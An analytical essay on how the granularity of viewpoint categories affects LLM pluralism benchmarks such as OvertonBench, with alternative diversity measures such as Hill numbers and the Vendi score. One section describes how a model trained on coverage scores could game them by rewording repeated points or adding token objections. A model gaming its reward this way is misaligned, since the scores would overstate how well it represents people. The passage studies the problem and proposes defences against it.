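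OvertonBench's rule falls between these two. It counts a group as covered if its members' average rating of an answer is at least 4. If two groups are both covered or both uncovered, merging them never changes that. If only one is covered, the merged group usually has the same status as the larger one. For example, if ten people give an average of 4.3 and two others an average of 3, the merged average is 4.08 and the group counts as covered. But with four others instead of two, the average is 3.93 and it doesn't.

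### Rescoring the two city-centre answers

Answer B makes one claim for the ban, about health, and three against it, one each about access, trade and fairness. The table starts with the ten claims as separate viewpoints, then merges them into the five reasons and finally into the two stances.

| Reference set | Viewpoints | A | B, if any part is enough | B, if every part is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
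| All claims separate | 10 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Health claims merged | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| Street life merged too | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Access merged too | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Fairness merged too (the five reasons) | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| The two stances | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0/2 = 0 |

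A scores higher than B when we count claims. When we count reasons or stances, B scores higher if including any part of one is enough to count it. If every part is required, A scores higher at both levels, because B fully covers only trade, which has a single claim.

A's score is the same under both rules because A contains either all or none of the claims in each group. But as the list gets shorter, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.29 when the early mergers combine claims that A contains, then rises back to 0.50 when the next ones combine claims that A leaves out.

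The intermediate rows matter because real reference sets often divide some reasons finely and others coarsely. Under the strict rule, A leads when the list has ten viewpoints and when it has five, but B leads when it has seven, so checking only the finest and coarsest lists would miss B's lead.

The reversal also occurs with weighted coverage. Suppose each of the ten claims is the main concern of 10% of residents. A's weighted coverage is 0.50 at every level under either rule, because no merger combines a claim A makes with one A omits. B's goes from 0.40 to 0.80 to 1.00 under the lenient rule, and from 0.40 to 0.10 to 0 under the strict one.

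A merger removes at most one covered viewpoint from each answer's count, so it changes the gap between two answers by at most one. Answer A led answer B by one claim, and two mergers put B ahead. An answer that leads by five viewpoints would still lead after any four mergers.

### How finely OvertonBench divides opinions

OvertonBench groups people by how they vote on each other's opinions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish the number of groups and each model's scores for the 15 political questions. With about 60 people per question, the number of groups ranged from 3 (on transgender rights) to 19 (on firing government workers). The average was 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the 45 questions about wider values.

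Covering a single group therefore adds 0.33 to the score on one question and 0.05 on another. An answer that covers exactly one group on every question would average 0.169. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use this figure as a baseline, and all eight models score above it. The baseline is the average of 1/K, where K is the number of groups on a question. If a coarser clustering halved K on every question, the baseline would double to 0.338, close to the 0.350 that the lowest-ranked model scored with the current groups. That model's score would probably change too, so the comparison would have to be redone.

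Covering only the largest group on each question gives a weighted score of 0.524. This baseline also depends on the clustering, because the largest group grows when it is merged with any other.

The two kinds of coverage can differ widely for the same answer. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered two of them, so its coverage was 0.154. Its weighted coverage was 0.820 because those two groups contained 82% of the participants.

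Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether questions with more groups had lower coverage. The correlation averaged −0.17, ranging from −0.05 for DeepSeek R1 to −0.29 for DeepSeek V3. They conclude that coverage is broadly stable as the number of viewpoints varies. With only 60 questions, a correlation of −0.17 could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that the correlation compares different questions. People may really hold more views about firing government workers than about transgender rights, and the correlation can't distinguish this from dividing the same views more finely. Testing the effect of granularity requires dividing the same votes in several ways.

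*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern, with the same limitation. On an entailment test, its trained version of Qwen2.5-3B averaged 54.6 on situations with five reference viewpoints and 42.3 on those with ten. It averaged 45.1 on those with more than ten, so the decline isn't steady.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models averaged 0.43 on the questions about values and 0.28 on the political ones, and they attribute the difference to the values questions having fewer groups. Fewer groups can explain only part of it. A model that covered one group per question would score about 0.18 on the values questions and 0.14 on the political ones, a difference of about 30%, while the models' actual scores differ by about 55%. Weighted coverage differs even more, at 0.53 and 0.32. So the models probably also represented people better on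 the values questions.

### Viewpoints with one member

Poole-Dayan and colleagues searched for the clustering with the best silhouette score on each question, trying minimum group sizes of one, three and five people. But the silhouette score doesn't measure how many people must hold a view for it to belong in the reference set, so one dissenter can count as a viewpoint on one question, while another question might require five people who share a view.

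Some of the group sizes can be calculated from the published figures. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight groups, but its weighted coverage was only 0.068. That is four of the 59 participants, so each of the four groups had one member. The same arithmetic gives one-person groups on at least 12 of the 15 political questions, and these make up at least 43 of the 144 groups, or 30%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe tiny groups as rare, which doesn't fit these questions. The paper doesn't give such figures for the questions about values.

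One-person groups can raise or lower a score. On the conversion therapy question, Claude covered two groups containing 50 of the 61 participants, and the other 11 participants were each in a group of their own. Claude's coverage was 0.154, but it would have been 1.00 if the researchers had excluded one-person groups. Every other model would also have scored 1.00, since all eight models covered both larger groups. The published scores on this question range from 0.154 to 0.385, and they differ only because the models satisfied different numbers of lone participants.

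On the Russia question, the effect is the opposite. Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3-27B each scored 0.500 by satisfying four people, and without the one-person groups they would score 0. Llama 4 Maverick also scored 0.500, but the groups it covered included 51 of the 59 participants.

One-person groups can also change which model ranks higher. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four groups containing four people in total and scored 0.444, while GPT-4.1 covered three groups containing 25 people and scored 0.333. Across all the political questions, DeepSeek R1 ranks second of the eight models on coverage but seventh on weighted coverage, so very small groups probably account for much of its high coverage rank.

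Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave out such a group when they illustrate the benchmark with a question about carbon emissions. Their illustration has three groups, of 49, 3 and 8 people. o4-mini covers the first group and Llama 4 Maverick the second, so each scores 0.33. In the paper's full results, the question has four groups and each model scores 0.25. The weights imply that the missing group is one person. Leaving that person out raised both scores by a third.

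Such groups may be worth keeping, because one person in 60 could stand for more than four million American adults. A test of pluralism that ignored everyone whose views nobody else in a small sample shared would miss the views that models are most likely to omit. But a sample of 60 can't show whether a lone participant represents millions of people or nobody else. Some participants may be alone only because they voted on few statements or misread one. Their ratings are also unreliable, since one person changing a rating from 3 to 4 turns an uncovered viewpoint into a covered one. A larger sample would help, because several participants should then share any view that millions of people hold.

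### What the sensitivity check tested

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether their model ranking depends on one of their choices, the average rating a group must give before it counts as covered. They lowered this cut-off from 4.0 to 3.9, 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6, and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For unweighted coverage on the full benchmark, the median tau was 0.64, which means that about five of the 28 pairs among the eight models switched order. For weighted coverage, it was 0.71, or about four pairs.

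The top three models stayed the same at every cut-off, and the rankings within each half of the benchmark were steadier, with medians between 0.84 and 0.93. These results partly support the paper's description of the ranking as highly robust. But lowering the cut-off by less than half a point changed the order of five of 28 pairs, which suggests that the order of the middle models means little. Those models' confidence intervals also overlap heavily.

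This check concerns matching, the decision on whether an answer satisfies a given group, and does not change the groups. The paper reports rankings only for the clustering the researchers selected for each question, not for the others they tried. They have released their data, so other people could calculate the rankings for those clusterings.

Clustering the viewpoints differently might change some rankings. Second and seventh place on the full benchmark are only 0.017 apart. With an average of 7.7 groups per question, merging one pair of groups on about seven of the 60 questions could close that gap, if each merger removed a covered group from one model's count and an uncovered group from the other's. That is the worst case, and many mergers would affect both models equally. But a different clustering would probably merge or split groups on most of the questions.

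The team was aware of the problem. In her account of the project, the first author wrote that she wanted a division fine enough to capture real minority views, but not so fine that majority views would "get split up and dominate the metric". The one-person groups suggest that the opposite happened on some political questions, where the majority fell into one or two groups and a long list of individuals outweighed it.

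In an earlier version of the study, published as a workshop paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used only three groups. They asked 100 people three political questions each, from a set of 30, and grouped them by whether they chose a ready-made liberal, conservative or neutral stance. o4-mini scored highest, as it later did on the 15 political questions that averaged 9.6 groups each. Gemma 3-27B underperformed in the workshop version but came fourth of eight on the later political questions. o4-mini's first place in both versions is weak evidence that its lead doesn't depend on the number of groups, because the participants and half the questions also changed.

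### The same outputs at several levels of detail

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of chatbots' coverage that scores the same answers and human opinions at several levels of granularity. The closest is probably Majer and colleagues' study of book reviews. When the models wrote as invented people, their ranking on perspectives (groups of whole reviews) was the reverse of their ranking on themes (groups of sentences).

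With the study's other two prompts, the two rankings were nearly unrelated rather than exactly reversed. When the models simply wrote a review, OLMo 2 1B came first on both measures, and the rank correlation between the measures was 0.10. The result was the same when the researchers increased the randomness of the models' writing.

Whether viewpoints are counted as themes or perspectives also affects which prompt seems best. Asking OLMo 2 1B to write as invented people raised its coverage of themes from 72.7% to 75.6% but lowered its coverage of perspectives from 43.4% to 39.5%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between books. The two levels also differ in more than how finely they divide viewpoints, because the five perspectives are not simply merged themes.

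A few studies in neighbouring fields have varied only granularity. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of language models used to analyse public comments, had models label comments in two stages and then grouped similar labels. It measured how often a model's second-stage label fell in the same group as its first-stage label. With 66 and 52 groups, Gemini was the most consistent, at 75.0% and 77.5%, while GPT scored 60.0% and 67.5%. With 36 groups, GPT scored 82.5% and Gemini 77.5%. Each percentage comes from 40 labels, so GPT's lead with 36 groups is only 33 labels to 31. But GPT's rise of 22.5 points between 66 and 36 groups came entirely from regrouping the same labels.

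Other measures are less sensitive to splitting and merging. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) asked models an open-ended question, such as what a language model could be used for, 1,000 times and treated two answers as equivalent if their embeddings were close enough. It then estimated what share of each model's repertoire had appeared in those answers. For the top six models, the share stayed between 20% and 25% at four thresholds. That is plausible because a looser threshold reduces both the number of distinct answers seen and the estimated number unseen. Coverage is also a ratio, but a merger can shrink the denominator alone by removing an uncovered viewpoint from the list.

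*Coverage, Not Averages* (2026), a study of search systems, divided a test collection into groups several times, using between 155 and 669 groups. Its main findings held for every grouping, but the gap between the groups with the best and worst search results grew from 0.20 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that increase is expected, because smaller groups produce more extreme averages by chance. This suggests that in pluralism tests, the overall score can be fairly stable even if the viewpoint that a model appears to serve worst changes with the grouping.

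The number of groups can vary widely with the clustering settings. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) grouped 73 website homepages by visual similarity under 60 combinations of settings and found between 3 and 12 groups. The researchers ruled out a minimum group size of two because they considered two sites a pair, not a type. They used the groups only for description and based their quantitative claims on measures that need no grouping. OvertonBench has a similar number of items per question, but it allows groups of one and its main score depends on the groups.

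### What a model gains from each kind of count

Granularity matters even more when developers train a model on a pluralism score, because the model learns to write whatever raises the count most easily.

With a fine-grained count, a model can raise its score by rewording a point it has already made. Suppose the reference set for the car ban divides cleaner air into soot, exhaust fumes and smog, which makes 12 claims instead of ten. A model that has already mentioned soot and has room for one more sentence gains 1/12 whether it adds smog or the shift workers who would have no way to get to work. If rewording is easier to learn, the model will describe dirty air in three ways before it mentions the shift workers.

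Fine-grained counts also favor longer texts, since almost any extra sentence might match another viewpoint. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses OvertonBench's method, with a slightly lower cut-off of 3.75, to measure how many factions of simulated lawmakers feel represented by a compromise statement. It warns that longer texts could inflate this score.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses several training rules to discourage a model from listing the same viewpoint in different words. Each viewpoint the model lists can match only one entry in the reference set, and each entry can be matched only once. The model also earns a uniqueness reward, equal to the number of distinct viewpoints it lists divided by the total number it lists. A list with near-duplicate lines receives a deduction of up to 0.2.

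These defences work only if the duplicate check and the reference set separate viewpoints in the same way. Suppose a reference set of five viewpoints includes both "cleaner air" and "less air pollution". A model has listed four distinct viewpoints, including cleaner air, and adds less air pollution as a fifth. Its coverage rises by 1/5. If the duplicate check catches the repetition, uniqueness falls from 4/4 to 4/5. With equal weights these changes cancel out, and the deduction for near-duplicates then lowers the total score. But if the check treats the two wordings as different, the model keeps the whole gain. One-to-one matching even makes the second wording necessary for full coverage, because one sentence can no longer count for both entries.

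Removing duplicates from the reference sets therefore matters too. The researchers did this, but redundant viewpoints remained in 9.2% of the situations, where a model could still gain by expressing the same viewpoint twice.

A coarse count has the opposite weakness, because one perfunctory objection can earn a large reward. If Answer A adds the sentence "Shops would lose customers", its coverage rises by 0.10 when the researcher counts claims, by 0.20 when they count reasons and by 0.50 when they count stances. Counting stances gives A a perfect score, so further training on that score would not improve the answer.

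Giving credit for a viewpoint only when an answer includes every part of it removes the reward for token objections. But an answer that made nine of the ten claims about the car ban, leaving out one of the two about access, would get no credit for the case against the ban. During training, a model might rarely produce a complete case for either side, so it would seldom receive any signal that it was improving.

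A rule between the two could count a group only if the output makes at least half of its claims. Grouped by reason, A would then score 0.40 and B 0.60, since B makes only one of the three health claims but at least half of those on access, trade and fairness. Grouped by stance, both would score 0.50. A model would need at least six of the ten claims for a full score under either grouping, so one stock sentence for the other side would no longer be enough. But the cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and someone still has to decide what counts as a separate claim.

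## Can breadth of opinion be measured without fixing one level of detail?

Coverage depends on how finely researchers divide opinions into viewpoints. They can avoid fixing one level of detail by replacing the list of viewpoints with a measure of how similar opinions are, an idea from ecology, or by keeping the list and reporting scores at several levels.

### Effective numbers

A plain count of species treats a species with one member like a species with thousands. Ecologists therefore often use an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the real mixture. For viewpoints held by shares p₁, p₂ and so on of a population, the formula is:

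diversity of order q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

The results for different values of q, called the order, are known as Hill numbers. Order 0 is the number of categories, and order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The formula is undefined at order 1, so researchers use its limit, the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that order 1 weights each category exactly by its share, while lower orders favour rare categories and higher orders favour common ones.

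Suppose the main concern about the car ban is health for 50% of residents, trade for 30%, access for 15% and fairness for 5%. The table shows what happens if a researcher splits one of these viewpoints into equal halves.

| Order | Original | Fairness split | Health split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 (+25%) | 5 (+25%) |
| 1 | 3.13 | 3.24 (+4%) | 4.43 (+41%) |
| 2 | 2.74 | 2.75 (+0.3%) | 4.17 (+52%) |

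Higher-order Hill numbers hardly change when the researcher splits the rare viewpoint, but they change more than the plain count when the researcher splits the common one. Jost points out that splitting every viewpoint in half doubles diversity at every order. Higher-order Hill numbers therefore protect only against over-splitting of rare viewpoints. They also make omissions harder to see. If fairness disappeared and the other shares grew in proportion, the plain count would fall by 25%, but the order-2 number would fall by only 9%.

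### Taking similarity into account

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), object that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. Their measure adds a similarity between each pair of species, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They first calculate how ordinary each species is, meaning its average similarity to a randomly chosen member of the community. The formula is then:

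diversity of order q = (p₁ × o₁^(q − 1) + p₂ × o₂^(q − 1) + …)^(1/(1 − q))

Here o₁ is the ordinariness of the first species. At order 2, diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly chosen individuals. If different species have no similarity, the diversities are the Hill numbers.

Suppose everyone in a sample wants cleaner air, so there is one viewpoint and diversity is 1. A researcher then splits it into two equal halves, "cleaner air" and "less air pollution", with a similarity of s:

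| | Cleaner air | Less air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 1 | s |
| Less air pollution | s | 1 |

If s is 1, each half has an ordinariness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the split leaves diversity at 1. If s is 0.5, ordinariness is 0.75 and diversity is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, at every order.

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) propose a related measure for machine learning. They divide the similarity matrix by the number of items and find its eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how evenly the items spread over independent directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues. For two items with similarity s = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75.

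| Similarity of the two halves | Leinster and Cobbold | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures ignore exact duplicates, but the Vendi score gives more credit for near-duplicates. Its advantage is that it depends on how differences combine. Suppose two statements have a similarity of 1 if they share a side and a subject, 0.5 if they share only one of these and 0 if they share neither. In one debate, two supporters of the ban talk about health and two opponents talk about trade. In another, one person on each side talks about each subject. Average similarity is 0.5 in both debates, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 2 for both. The Vendi score is 2 for the first debate and 2.83 for the second, which contains four combinations of side and subject instead of two.

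Similarity measures also deal well with chains. The four statements running from "Cars should be kept out" to "Drivers should be able to come in whenever they like" could form one, two or three groups, partly by chance. Computed from the same cosines, Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 diversity is always 1.28 and the Vendi score is always 1.67.

The Vendi score can also be computed at different orders. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

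These measures don't need a reference set, so they don't show whether people hold the opinions a model expresses. A model could raise its score by inventing strange opinions. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

### Do cluster counts and Vendi scores agree?

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) applied both measures, the number of clusters and the Vendi score, to the same opinions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, either as ordinary assistants or as invented people. The prompts described these people in varying detail, from an occupation alone to a full biography. The models gave a single answer, continued over three turns or took part in a group discussion. A language model then extracted the individual opinions, and a program clustered their embeddings and calculated the Vendi score. Both measures increase with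 the number of opinions, so Yao repeatedly drew samples of equal size and averaged the results, a method ecologists call rarefaction.

The two measures usually agreed about large differences. Yao's figures allow 19 comparisons between ordinary assistants and people with full biographies, and both measures were higher for the people in 18 of them. The exception was Kimi K2.5 in group discussions, where the number of clusters fell from 110.9 to 104.4 while the Vendi score rose from 34.4 to 41.3. Between people with only an occupation and people with full biographies, the measures moved in opposite directions in 5 of 19 comparisons, but in 4 of those the cluster count changed by less than 1%. Both measures use the same embeddings and would share their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures.

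In a separate test, Yao told the participants in a discussion to add positions, reasons or conditions that nobody had expressed. This instruction produced almost the same number of clusters as a neutral one (57.1 versus 57.3) but a lower Vendi score (23.4 versus 26.7). Yao suggests that the participants added many small variants of existing positions. If so, the Vendi score correctly discounted those variants.

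### Coverage without categories

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, do compare models with people. They turn human and model responses into embeddings and count a human response as covered if a model response lies within a set distance of it:

category-free coverage = human responses with a model response nearby ÷ all human responses

The distance used is the median from each human response to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. The method also calculates the share of model responses that lie near a human one, which serves as precision.

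In their illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Coverage is 3/4, because the model's first suggestion covers both human answers about lassos. Counting distinct uses instead would merge those two answers and give 2/3. Category-free coverage therefore behaves like weighted coverage. Splitting a viewpoint can't inflate the score, because each human answer counts once, but missing a rare viewpoint lowers the score only slightly.

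Even people don't cover everything that other people say, so Yang and colleagues compare each model with a second human sample of the same size. On three tasks, this second sample covered about 89% of the responses in the first. Five open models covered 50% to 55% on average at the more random of two settings. The next table shows the models' coverage as a share of the human figure, averaged over both settings, for four choices of distance.

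| Distance (percentile) | Uses for a rope | Ten unrelated words | Harry Potter fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 50th (main result) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 75th | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 90th | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Models cover less than people for all four distances and three embedding programs, but the size of the gap varies across them. On the rope task, models reach between a fifth and three quarters of the human level.

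The method can also show where models fall short of people. On the rope task, the best model reached 70% of the human level overall but 41% for the 30% of responses least like the others. All five models were small and none of the tasks asked for opinions, so these percentages are weak evidence of how today's leading chatbots handle political questions.

### Estimating answers that have not appeared

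*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, which found that models had shown 20% to 25% of their estimated repertoire at four clustering thresholds, uses a method that statisticians developed for unseen species. Answers that appear only once or twice suggest that others narrowly failed to appear. In the simplest version, the number of new answers to expect in a second batch of the same size is:

answers seen once − answers seen twice + answers seen three times − …

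If 30 answers appear once, 12 twice, 4 three times and none more often, a second batch should contain about 22 new ones.

The study used a smoothed version to extrapolate to 100 times as many questions. With the study's settings, the formula would give a share of 15% if every answer had appeared exactly once, however large the model's true repertoire was. The narrow range across thresholds may therefore be partly due to the formula. The method was accurate when the researchers checked it against held-out data, but those checks involved theorems and diseases and extrapolated to at most three times as many answers.

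The same reasoning can show whether a reference set is complete. The chance that the next person holds an unlisted viewpoint is roughly the number of viewpoints held by only one person divided by the number of people. OvertonBench's 15 political questions had about 60 participants each and at least 43 one-person groups in total, which gives a chance of about 5%. This estimate still depends on the level of detail, because dividing viewpoints more finely would create more one-person groups.

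### Where the decision about detail goes

The main objection to all these methods is that they move the decision about level of detail into the similarity measure. The choice of measure can change which answer counts as broader, as it does for answers A and B. Suppose a researcher gives two claims a similarity of 0.1 if they support the same reason and 0 otherwise. Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 diversity is then 4.3 for A's five claims and 4.0 for B's four. If the researcher instead uses 0.5 for the same reason, 0.25 for different reasons on the same side and 0 for opposite sides, A falls to 2.1 and B to 2.9.

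Researchers who calculate similarities with a program still choose a level of detail, but the choice is less visible. Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting a distance d into a similarity with the formula e^(−u × d), where the researcher picks the constant u. For two equally common viewpoints at a distance of 1, diversity rises from 1.24 when u is 0.5 to 1.91 when u is 3.

Besides missing small changes of wording that reverse a position, embeddings may separate two statements of the same opinion because their styles differ. The fan fiction passages that a model reached contained more dialogue and fewer sentence fragments than the ones it missed. A test of opinions should ignore such differences in style, although they matter in fiction.

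Defenders can reply that every count needs some rule of sameness, and that small errors in a graded rule affect the result less. If a similarity is 0.64 instead of 0.66, measured diversity barely changes, but with a clustering threshold of 0.65 the same difference could determine whether two groups merge. Researchers can also supply better similarities, for example by having a judge model compare positions and setting the similarity of opposite sides to 0. The Vendi score restricts which similarities they can use, because it requires a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If a judge model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, its yes-or-no answers break that condition. Leinster and Cobbold's measure still works in that case, and it even accepts similarities that differ by direction, such as whether one answer entails another.

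Tests against human judgement give this reply limited support. Yang and colleagues had two people compare human responses with the nearest model response, without knowing which the program had counted as covered. For uses of a rope, they judged 76% of covered pairs and 25% of uncovered pairs clearly similar. For events in the fan fiction, the figures were 22% and 6%. The distance therefore tracks human judgements of similarity to some extent, but most "covered" stories did not have events clearly similar to those in the nearest model story. The two people agreed only moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

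Yao had 27 people judge breadth directly by comparing pairs of answers and saying which contained the broader range of substantively different viewpoints. They chose the answer from a person with a full biography 27% of the time and the one from a person with only an occupation 44% of the time. Average embedding distance, by contrast, was slightly higher with full biographies for most models. The human preference could be due to chance, and agreement among raters was low (alpha = 0.13). But Yao had also told the raters to ignore biographical detail unless it introduced a new point, an instruction that can't be applied to embeddings. Yao doesn't present the study as a validation of the embedding measures, which were calculated on large sets of opinions rather than on single answers like those the raters compared.

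### Reporting several levels

Keeping the categories and publishing more than one score is less elegant, but readers can see what each number counts. This takes little extra work with a two-level codebook. Coders label each claim once, and the broader scores can be calculated from those labels because every claim belongs to a reason and every reason to a side. Here are the scores for A and B, counting a reason or side as covered if at least one claim falls under it.

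| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sides covered | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reasons covered | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claims covered | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claims covered within the reasons it mentions | 5 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

The ranking changes with the level of detail because A covers less ground than B but covers it more thoroughly, as the last row shows. A council could decide whether it needs breadth or depth. It could also look up the missing reasons by name, which it couldn't do with a Vendi score. However, coders have to apply the narrow categories and disagree more when they do, so the researcher should also report agreement at each level.

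If a program forms the groups, the researcher can plot each model's score against the clustering threshold. If two models' curves never cross, one outranks the other at every level of detail. Leinster and Cobbold recommend a similar plot of diversity against the order q, which shows whether a ranking depends on the weight given to rare species. The ends of a threshold curve are of little use. At a very strict threshold, almost every opinion forms its own group, so the count mostly reflects how much a model wrote.

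When many models are compared, the share of pairs whose order stays the same at every threshold is a useful summary. Yao published cluster counts for seven of DeepSeek's conditions at five thresholds, from 0.55 to 0.75. Of the 21 pairs of conditions, 15 kept the same order. But 11 of those 15 included at least one of two conditions with far higher counts than the rest, and only 4 of the 10 pairs among the other five conditions were stable. The counts were not adjusted for the number of opinions, which probably explains some of the changes in order.

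The percentage of model pairs whose order stays the same across thresholds depends on which models a researcher includes, and a few very weak models would make any benchmark look stable. It also depends on the range of thresholds, so the researcher should choose the range before seeing the scores. A list of the stable pairs is more useful than the percentage alone, because someone choosing between two models can check whether their order depends on the threshold.
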